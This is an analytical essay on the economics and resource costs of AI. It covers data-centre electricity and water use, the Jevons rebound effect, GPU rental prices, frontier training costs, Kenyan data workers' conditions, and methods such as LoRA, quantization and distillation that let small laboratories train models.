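The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand. Our World in Data puts the current share at about 1.5%. Data-centre demand grew by 17% in 2025, while all electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency's slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), show consumption tripling at these sites by 2030 and rising by 40% at conventional ones.

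Simple chatbot questions account for little of this. The IEA calculates that if every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres already use. Kauf says the projected growth depends on newer uses such as agents. This makes the growth hard to forecast, since nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often people use AI or for what.

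The 485 terawatt-hours include email, video and every other data-centre service, so the figure overstates AI's electricity use, but it leaves out chip factories. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the present level and about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Water figures are less complete. The programmer Simon Willison puts Google's water use in 2025 at 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres), but according to research that Farid and colleagues cite, fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure how efficiently they use water.

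### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption by making coal a better buy and opening up new uses for it. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his verdict that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and usually reserve the term Jevons' paradox for cases where total consumption rises.

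Efficiency savings can raise total energy use by lowering prices. A better method cuts the energy needed for each use, which lowers the provider's costs. If competition forces the provider to pass on the saving, the price falls too. Existing customers then buy more, and some people find uses that weren't worth paying for before. Total energy use rises if the number of uses grows enough to outweigh the saving on each one.

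Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in price raises use by about 0.5%. Suppose that the price p falls in proportion to the energy per use e, and that Q is the number of uses. Then

Q ∝ p^(−ε) ∝ e^(−ε)

total energy = e × Q ∝ e^(1−ε)

Halving the energy per use has the following results, with the old level of use and of total energy set to 1:

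| Elasticity ε | Number of uses | Total energy | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names an efficiency gain and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. Strictly, demand is elastic only when ε is above 1, but the table shows that a weaker response still cancels part of the saving. Above 1, total energy use rises, which economists call backfire, and they have argued for decades about how common it is. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons and later Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes thought it inevitable. Others deny it, but extensive theoretical work has shown that it is at least a reasonable hypothesis, and several broader studies have tended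 to support it.

The formula assumes that price falls in proportion to energy use, which is often false for rented chips. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for the 7-billion-parameter run costs about $615, or 5–6% of the $11,000 rent. Better cooling that halved the electricity would lower the price by less than 3%. Even with ε at 1.5, use would grow by only about 4%, so nearly all of the electricity saving would remain. An algorithm that halves the number of operations also halves the chip time, so the price can fall by half. Rebound is therefore a much greater risk with algorithmic efficiency than with savings in electricity alone.

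### Jevons' paradox in AI

Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied the paradox to AI in 2025. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's systemic environmental risks, draws on their distinction between direct rebound, when people use a more efficient system more, and indirect rebound, when people spend the time or money AI saves them on something else that consumes resources. It also cites their point that market pressures in the AI industry strongly influence the size of the rebound. A company that competes on growth has good reason to spend its savings on gaining customers or building a larger model. On this argument, nobody can tell whether an efficient method helps the environment without knowing what its owner will do with the money saved. Luccioni and colleagues also criticised reporting that covers only direct operating effects, because it leaves indirect and rebound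 effects out of a company's accounts.

Kunkel and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of computing, where more efficient chips and data centres lowered costs and so led to more computing. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, the pattern is likely to continue, and if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider deployment.

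But AI use could also have grown because models became able to do things that no earlier model could do at any price, such as long programming tasks. The IEA attributes energy demand to a combination of efficiency, uptake and changing capabilities. Ostrovsky also combines them, describing developers who build larger models that outweigh the savings and customers who want those models because they are better. If people would have paid for the new abilities without the efficiency gains, those gains reduced the electricity needed for growth that would have happened anyway. *Expert Assessment* claims that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains, with a net harm to the environment, but proving this would require showing how much the companies would have grown without the gains.

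Older data-centre figures fit both explanations equally well. Farid and colleagues cite a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues, who found that the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use rose by only 6%. Electricity per unit of computing therefore fell by 84%, which many people take as proof that efficiency works. But if the lower cost caused all of the growth, the figures imply an elasticity of about 1.03, and rebound consumed the entire saving.

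### The test of installed computing

The best recent data on AI chips have the same limitation. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

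In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold, while its capacity for arithmetic operations rose 2.6-fold. Li's measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model can produce text. Newer chips have improved both, so each unit of arithmetic now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work.

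Efficiency gains have not stopped power demand from rising. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold. Without efficiency gains, power would have had to grow as fast as computing.

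Such numbers are a weak basis for calculating a rebound. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and the IEA says AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. Electricity per unit of computing therefore seems to have halved. The formula then gives an elasticity of about 1.6, which would be well into backfire.

That result would be of very little use. The stock of chips is a count at the end of a year, while electricity use is a sum over the year, and a chip sold in December may not run until spring. Epoch AI also tracks chips wherever they are, while the IEA tracks a type of building. A more serious problem is that the stock of chips measures capacity rather than use. Companies buy chips for customers they hope to have in two years, and they would do so even with no gain in efficiency if they expected better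 models.

In a simple rebound, people buy more because the price has dropped. But the H100's hourly rent rose in the spring of 2026 and again in August, while the number of chips kept growing. When price and quantity rise together, demand must have grown. Some of that growth could be an indirect rebound, because an hour of chip time is worth more when it produces more text. Some must come from better models and more users, but the sales data and rents don't show how much.

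Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. That growth doesn't settle whether savings raise total use either. According to the analysis, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and many providers changed their prices over the period. Efficiency also raises demand for compute by making new uses affordable, and lowers it by letting small models do work that used to need large ones.

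A better test would follow customers before and after a provider cuts the price of a model that otherwise stays the same. It would need records that only the companies have, including those of rival providers, because a customer who switches adds nothing to total use.

### Why chips can stay scarce

The price matters more to universities than the cause. Chip supply can't expand quickly. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027, and data centres also wait years for grid connections and transformers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, well below the growth in tokens. When demand exceeds supply, rents rise until some buyers drop out, and groups funded by fixed grants are likely to be among them.

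An efficiency gain can raise the price of chip time for people it does not help. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises an inference system's output by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. A company that can sell the extra output at close to the old price can pay much more for each hour of chip time. The technique does not speed up ordinary training, so the university's 7-billion-parameter run still takes 4,100 hours, and each hour now costs more.

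If the gain does apply to training, it lowers costs only if it more than offsets any rise in GPU rents. After H100 rents rose in August 2026, a group paying Ornn's rate would have needed a method with 18% fewer operations just to keep its costs the same.

Groups that only query models are better off. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. In a shortage, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones that soon match today's best. A psychologist who needs 10,000 answers from a competent model can switch to one of these smaller models.

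This kind of scarcity can end. The surplus that The Information described in late November 2026 lowered rental prices again, and if chip makers build more chips than companies can use, a method that needs fewer operations will save universities money too.

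## Economic and social costs: prices, ownership, labour and local burdens

Lower rental prices for chips help a university that wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model, but they help much less with frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The final training run for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the research behind it costs several times more. AI development also burdens the people who label the data and the places that supply the water and electricity.

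### What a frontier training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) examined 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It estimated each training run's hardware cost by spreading the price of chips, servers and network equipment over their working life and assigning the run its share, using 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, found that the cost of a frontier run was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

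The cost of the most expensive training runs has since grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost over time using Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, whereas the earlier trend would have made it about 18 times. One interruption came when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, after raising training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. Epoch AI expected growth to resume because companies had kept building data centres.

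Such estimates are rough, as the one for GPT-4.5 shows. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Middle values give a cost of about $390 million for 185 million GPU-hours, some 450 times the computing used for the 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost table. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values $1.2 billion.

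Epoch AI's 2024 estimates put hardware at 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff at 29–49% and energy at only 2–6%. If staff made up 40% of the total, a method that halved the computing would cut the total by about 30%.

### Final runs and the experiments behind them

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of their research and development compute spending OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each devote to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each model the companies released, converted those into chip hours and dollars, and compared the total with the disclosed spending. They assumed a one-quarter delay between paying for the computing and releasing the model.

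| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. The OpenAI figure is the least certain because it depends on documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the year's last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share would fall to about 12%.

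Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail or wait for one another, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of the dollars in the table. They would still be the larger expense for anyone trying to do the same research.

A follower might avoid much of this expense. Once a leading company has found out what works, others can learn it from publications, departing staff or the model's own answers, and then pay for little more than the final run. If so, companies trailing the frontier should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

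Epoch AI has argued that copying gives smaller laboratories less of an advantage than it seems to. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, and the largest companies copy too, especially from open models and academic papers. Researchers also move between smaller and larger companies in both directions. I would add that a published recipe seldom lists the variants that failed, which a group will need to know about if it wants to change the recipe.

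Research budgets have grown sharply since 2024. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market prospectus (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Less than a third of the first-half spending went on serving customers, and most went on research and development (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The research and development share was therefore at least $4.5 billion in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024.

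Coding agents are now a second research cost for companies, one that grows with their computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI runs the agents on its own models, whereas a university has to pay the list price for the same help.

### Why size lowers the cost of computing

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Over five years that comes to $42.5 billion, and the owner has spent 89% of it before the first job starts. Each useful hour therefore costs nearly twice as much if the chips are idle half the time. A large company can fill quiet hours by serving customers or running low-priority experiments, but a university department that buys chips for the weeks before a conference deadline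 may have little use for them afterwards.

Software adds another fixed cost. Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns its work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The system lowers the company's costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier, but building one would make little sense for a laboratory with sixteen GPUs.

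Large buyers can also reserve computing years ahead. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the Colossus data centres. A fixed payment protects the buyer when rents jump, as they did in August 2026, but leaves it overpaying if rents collapse. Forlini puts Anthropic's future commitments at $542–567 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion, which probably includes the $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of data-centre leases that Forlini lists separately. Suppliers help finance this expansion, and Broadcom, a chip designer, may provide Anthropic with $42 billion.

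Even a buyer as large as Anthropic worries about depending on the companies that own the computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from what it orders. It is responding by leasing data centres that its partners will build and manage. A research group that rents a few dozen chips faces the same conflict of interest but has no such alternative.

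Still, Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers with the most computing probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest probably goes to other cloud customers or other AI products, for instance. OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks may have put it narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, whose total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The 410,000 GPU-hours of the 70-billion-parameter run equal about 15 minutes of OpenAI's capacity.

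These figures describe who uses the chips, which can differ from who owns them, because a cloud company can rent its chips to hundreds of others. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to be spending more on capital investment than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026. Few newcomers could match that spending, although small laboratories would gain if it led to another surplus of chips.

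### Did shortages raise prices for small buyers?

Chip rental prices rose for much of 2026. H100 rents increased in spring and again in August in markets where smaller customers also buy, although the indices are averages and do not show what universities paid. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fail to meet demand. It also described computing costs as plummeting, which is true of the cost per answer but not of H100 rents.

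Memory is a likely cause of higher purchase prices, but the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63%. If the cost of other components had stayed constant, memory costs per chip would have risen by 57% and total component costs by 30%. But newer chips carry more memory, so part of the increase pays for a better product. The figures cover chip designers' spending on components, and a laboratory buying a single server might face a larger or smaller increase.

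### Data workers' pay and conditions

Developers pay people to label examples, remove harmful material and judge which of two answers is better. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 such workers in Kenya in December 2025 through a messaging channel organised by a local data workers' collective. The most common pay was $200–300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker at the midpoint of both ranges would earn about $1.15 an hour, less than half the $2.74 it cost to rent an H100 GPU for an hour in October 2026.

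Two-thirds of the respondents had seen graphic content at work, and 60 saw it every day. The survey found no consistent link between exposure and salary, even among people with similar hours and experience. Women generally reported shorter hours and lower pay than men, who did more content moderation and saw more graphic material.

Responsibility for these conditions is hard to establish. Of the 134 workers, 79 said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. Half of them reported daily exposure to graphic content, compared with about a third of the other workers. Wilson and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't prove working for the companies caused the exposure, because the questionnaire did not separate current jobs from past ones. Data work also often passes through platforms and subcontractors, so some respondents may have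 meant that they worked on a company's project, not that it employed them.

The sample has other limits. People who join a workers' collective may have more complaints than those who don't. But most respondents had at least four years' experience, so newcomers on lower pay may be missing. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are among the estimated 1.2 million Kenyans who do gig work online. Earlier interviews with data workers in India and Madagascar, which Wilson and colleagues cite, also found close surveillance and rising productivity targets.

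Data work provides income where formal jobs are scarce, and Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. They argue that the same scarcity weakens workers' bargaining power, because a worker who refuses the pay or the material is easy to replace.

### Communities near data centres

More figures are available for water than for any other local burden. Farid and colleagues cite research showing that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's data-centre servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint when each litre is weighted by local scarcity. A server there therefore adds, on average, about nine times as much to the weighted total as one elsewhere. They also cite research showing that around 97% of data centres' water comes from municipal drinking-water systems, and that two-thirds of new data centres are in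 water-stressed regions. The server figures predate the AI boom and cover every kind of data centre.

Operators rarely report the water they use on site separately from the water used to generate their electricity, so it is difficult for a town to check its own share. Operators could reduce their water use by moving work between sites. Farid and colleagues describe a simulation of four American data centres in which moving jobs such as backups and search indexing cut water use by 25%. Training could also be moved, since nobody is waiting for an answer within seconds.

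Microsoft's planned $106 billion data centre in Wisconsin would have a capacity of 3.33 gigawatts, and Wilson and colleagues calculate that it would use as much electricity as 3.3 million of the state's households. Residents would subsidise the data centre through their bills if regulators let the utility spread the cost of new power stations and lines over all its customers instead of charging the operator its full share. The effect on local air quality depends on whether the operator burns gas on site and how often it runs its backup generators.

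Researchers have studied these effects very little. Of the 768 studies of AI and human well-being that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, only 1%, or about eight, looked at the social effects of producing and running the computing, including those of data labour, mining and the siting of data centres. Most of the review's sources date from before 2025, so it will have missed newer local investigations.

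### Countries that supply labour but host little computing

Data centres cluster in the United States, Western Europe, China, Australia and Canada. Wilson and colleagues cite projections that the United States alone will receive more than half of the world's data-centre investment over five years. Research data is also stored unevenly. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, American servers held 552,713 datasets and servers in the European Union held 316.

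Kenya supplies labour to the AI industry, while the data centres and most of the revenue are elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues argue that AI development systematically shifts risks to the global South, but a survey in one country can't establish a worldwide pattern. The argument about countries that mine the minerals for chips is supported by even less data. Critics can locate the mines, but to measure the burden they would need to know how much of each mine's output goes into AI chips and what local people gained or lost.

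### Who chooses the research questions

The economic and social costs both figure in the claim that the owners of computing choose which questions researchers study, while the people who bear the costs have little say. The owners' spending is well documented, but its effect on research is harder to prove. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is AI that helps to improve AI, and a company with that plan has an obvious reason to direct its experiments towards it. But companies also take up questions from academic papers, and some of their research would interest universities too. Measuring the effect of ownership would require knowing which experiments outsiders would have run with the same chips.

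The second part has some indirect support. Wilson and colleagues found that English makes up 57% of the volume of text datasets on Hugging Face, but only 18% of the world's people speak it. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish are among the languages with too little data for their number of speakers. This shows whose language the field works in, although it could also reflect who uploads data and what is available online. The Kenyan survey covered pay and conditions, but not whether workers had any influence on the projects. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that even studies of AI's effects on well-being seldom use participatory methods, which involve the people affected.

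Wilson and colleagues recommend that developers report the labour and environmental impacts of their datasets and use less data where they can. Using less data would also make training cheaper. The effect on data workers is less certain, because a laboratory that needs half as many labelled examples exposes fewer people to graphic material but also gives fewer people paid work.

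## Methods that let small laboratories do more

The idea that reducing computation would also open AI research to more people goes back to two papers from the summer of 2019. Both papers attributed the carbon footprint of training and the cost of doing research to the same trend towards larger experiments.

### Green AI

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions and cloud-computing costs of several language models. They also used project logs to estimate the cost of developing one of their own models, which analyses the grammar of sentences. Training it once would have cost $52–175 in rented computing, but the 4,789 jobs the team ran over 172 days to develop it would have cost $103,000–350,000, about 2,000 times as much.

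Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, so that others could judge whether they could afford to retrain it. They wanted academics to have equitable access to computing, preferably through a shared, government-funded centre, because researchers with good ideas but no access to chips would have to work on something else. They also urged researchers to prioritise efficient algorithms and hardware.

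A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the programme its name. They defined Green AI as research that produces new results without increasing computational cost, and ideally while reducing it. "Red AI" buys better results with more computing. In a sample of 60 conference papers, between 75% and 90% at each of three conferences aimed mainly at accuracy. They summarised the cost of a result as

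Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of experiments with different settings. They wanted efficiency to count alongside accuracy when researchers judge a paper, and asked authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model. The aim was that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

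Neither paper tested whether efficiency brings in new researchers. Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting operations, but acknowledged that this leaves out memory, which often determines whether a small group can run a language model. Later work also focused somewhat less on access. Most of the later definitions in the review *Green AI* (2025) emphasise energy or carbon, although one includes the aim of "environmentally friendly and inclusive" models.

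### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB, which fits easily on a good gaming card. Training all of them takes 16 bytes each, or the 112 GB mentioned earlier. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, break down the 16 bytes for Adam, the most common optimiser:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16-bit precision
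- 2 bytes for its gradient, the result of the backward pass
- 4 bytes for a more precise, 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this breakdown. Freezing the model removes most of this memory, because a frozen parameter needs no gradient, precise copy or averages. The researcher instead trains a small addition, assumed in the table to have 0.2% as many parameters as the model.

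| | Train everything | Freeze the model at 16 bits | Freeze the model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | 14 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Their gradients | 14 GB | none | none |
| Their 32-bit copies and averages | 84 GB | none | none |
| Small addition, with all its training data | none | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Total before activations | 112 GB | about 14.2 GB | about 3.7 GB |

Activations are the intermediate results that the chip keeps from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that activations take up 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recalculating most of them when needed, instead of storing them, cuts this to about 8 GB but requires 33% more computing.

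Measured totals are therefore higher than those in the table. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) reports peak memory use of about 20.5 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model with its frozen weights stored at 16 bits, and about 11 GB at 4 bits. Either fits on an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory that cost about $1,300 in 2024.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

The usual form of the small addition is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each grid of weights W in the model, it trains two thin grids, B and A, and uses

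W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the researcher trains only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A higher rank gives the addition more room to learn. On GPT-3, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA's inventors matched or beat full fine-tuning with 10,000 times fewer trained parameters.

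LoRA reduces memory use much more than computation. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, and the backward pass still carries the error back through its layers. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which account for about two of the six operations per parameter per token. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about how much LoRA reduces a model's quality. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added parameters, as it does when training a model from scratch. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from whether its answers are correct, even rank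 1 was enough. The company attributes this to each correct-or-incorrect mark carrying only about one bit of information. Its mathematics experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the model had to learn from about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 addition had 3 million parameters. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that LoRA at a sufficient rank could teach a 1-billion-parameter model new facts as well as full training did.

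Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found a large gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA when they taught models to follow procedures with many branches, such as handling an insurance claim. An AI judge scored the resulting conversations from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the highest rank doing worst. On insurance claims, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA scored 2.10 at rank 128. The gap was small for Zoom technical support, where full fine-tuning scored 4.50 and LoRA 4.14. They also found that even the best possible rank-128 approximation of full fine-tuning's weight changes would capture only 43–51% of them.

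Both findings could be right. Thinking Machines Lab mostly compared losses in its supervised experiments, and Dennis and colleagues found that LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well, so comparing losses alone would not have revealed the failure. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, but it was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines Lab found best. A laboratory that can afford only LoRA should therefore interpret negative results carefully, because LoRA itself may be the reason a model fails to learn a procedure.

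LoRA is most useful for questions that require training many variants of one model, such as how the choice of training examples changes its behaviour. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained more than 1,000 models this way and found that 9,000 well-chosen examples could produce a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from another collection. Few universities could have made that comparison with full fine-tuning.

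### Quantization

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, usually of 64, and stores a scaling constant for each block. QLoRA, developed by Dettmers and colleagues, spaces the 16 values to suit the bell-shaped distribution of a model's weights and compresses the scaling constants too. It keeps the frozen model at 4 bits and trains the added LoRA weights at 16 bits. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, little enough to fit on one professional GPU.

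After 24 hours of fine-tuning on such a card, the model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a popular chatbot test. Dettmers and colleagues themselves warned that such tests were not trustworthy. The score is therefore weak evidence that a university could match a company's model, but the memory saving is much better established.

QLoRA makes training slower because the chip has to convert the weights back to 16 bits in every pass. Islam cites studies in which it ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of ordinary LoRA. Leaving a fifth of the layers at 16 bits made training about 5% faster with no measurable loss of accuracy, but used somewhat more memory. The computer may also need far more memory to load a model than to train it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that occupies about 18 GB on the chip but briefly needs about 80 GB of disk space and ordinary memory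 while the software compresses it.

The accuracy lost to compression differs by language. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested four small models in eight languages before and after compression to 4 bits. One version of Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.3 percentage points in English and 11.4 in Arabic, though it lost slightly less in Hindi than in English. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model, from Alibaba, fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian, below the 10% expected from guessing. Step-by-step reasoning, which Soualhi switched off, might have recovered some of the loss. Still, a group in Cairo that relies on compression to run a model may get a worse one than a group in London with the same graphics card. Soualhi is an independent researcher in Kuala Lumpur, and models this small make such a study possible without an institution's computing resources.

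Compression can also lengthen the output of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that 4-bit versions usually kept most of their accuracy but wrote more. On one set of problems, a compressed 4-billion-parameter model took 292 seconds and the original 285, even though compression typically lets the chip produce each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. At 3 bits, two of the four compression methods they tried made the model's reasoning nearly four times as long on average. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) traced many errors to this longer reasoning. In up to 52% of failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

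Compression lets people with a single GPU study how models behave and what happens inside them. But anyone who studies reasoning on a 4-bit model could mistake an effect of the compression for a property of the model. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that compressing only the weights to 4 bits, or both weights and activations to 8, could be nearly lossless with the right method, though performance dropped more on harder problems. Researchers could check cheaply whether compression affected their results by repeating part of the experiment at 16 bits on a rented GPU.

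### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces the training material for a small "student" model. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities for each token, which generally require access to the teacher itself. Distillation saves the cost of collecting examples from people, and the student is much cheaper to run than the teacher.

Dennis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,912 conversations for travel booking, 6,264 for Zoom support and 2,700 for insurance, then used them to train models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In related work, they report that small models trained this way came close to the quality of leading models on such procedures, at about a hundredth of the cost of a system that directs a large model step by step.

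The student learns the tasks in its training material and may do much worse on others. It can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Evaluation is harder because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the customers and judged the results. When Dennis and colleagues repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, full fine-tuning still beat LoRA everywhere, but by less. Distillation lets small groups study how much of a large model's skill fits into a small one and which examples transfer it, but it reveals little about how the teacher acquired that skill.

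### Sparse models

A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model splits many of its layers into parallel parts called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it takes roughly a tenth of the computing needed for an ordinary model of the same size.

The chip still has to store every expert, because the next token may need a different one. At 16 bits, the parameters take about 60 GB, compared with 6 GB for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model that does about the same work per token. Sparse models therefore suit someone whose hardware has plenty of memory better than a student with one card, unless the student compresses them. *What Broke & Why* fits the 60 GB model into 18 GB.

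The sparse model also seems to tolerate compression well. Lian and colleagues found that the simplest 4-bit rounding lowered an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on reasoning tasks by 11.3 points but did not lower the sparse model's score. One such pair is not enough to tell whether sparsity or total size made the difference. Small groups can use released sparse models to study how experts specialise and how routers select them, but testing a new kind of router usually requires training a model with it.

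### Small runs and extrapolation

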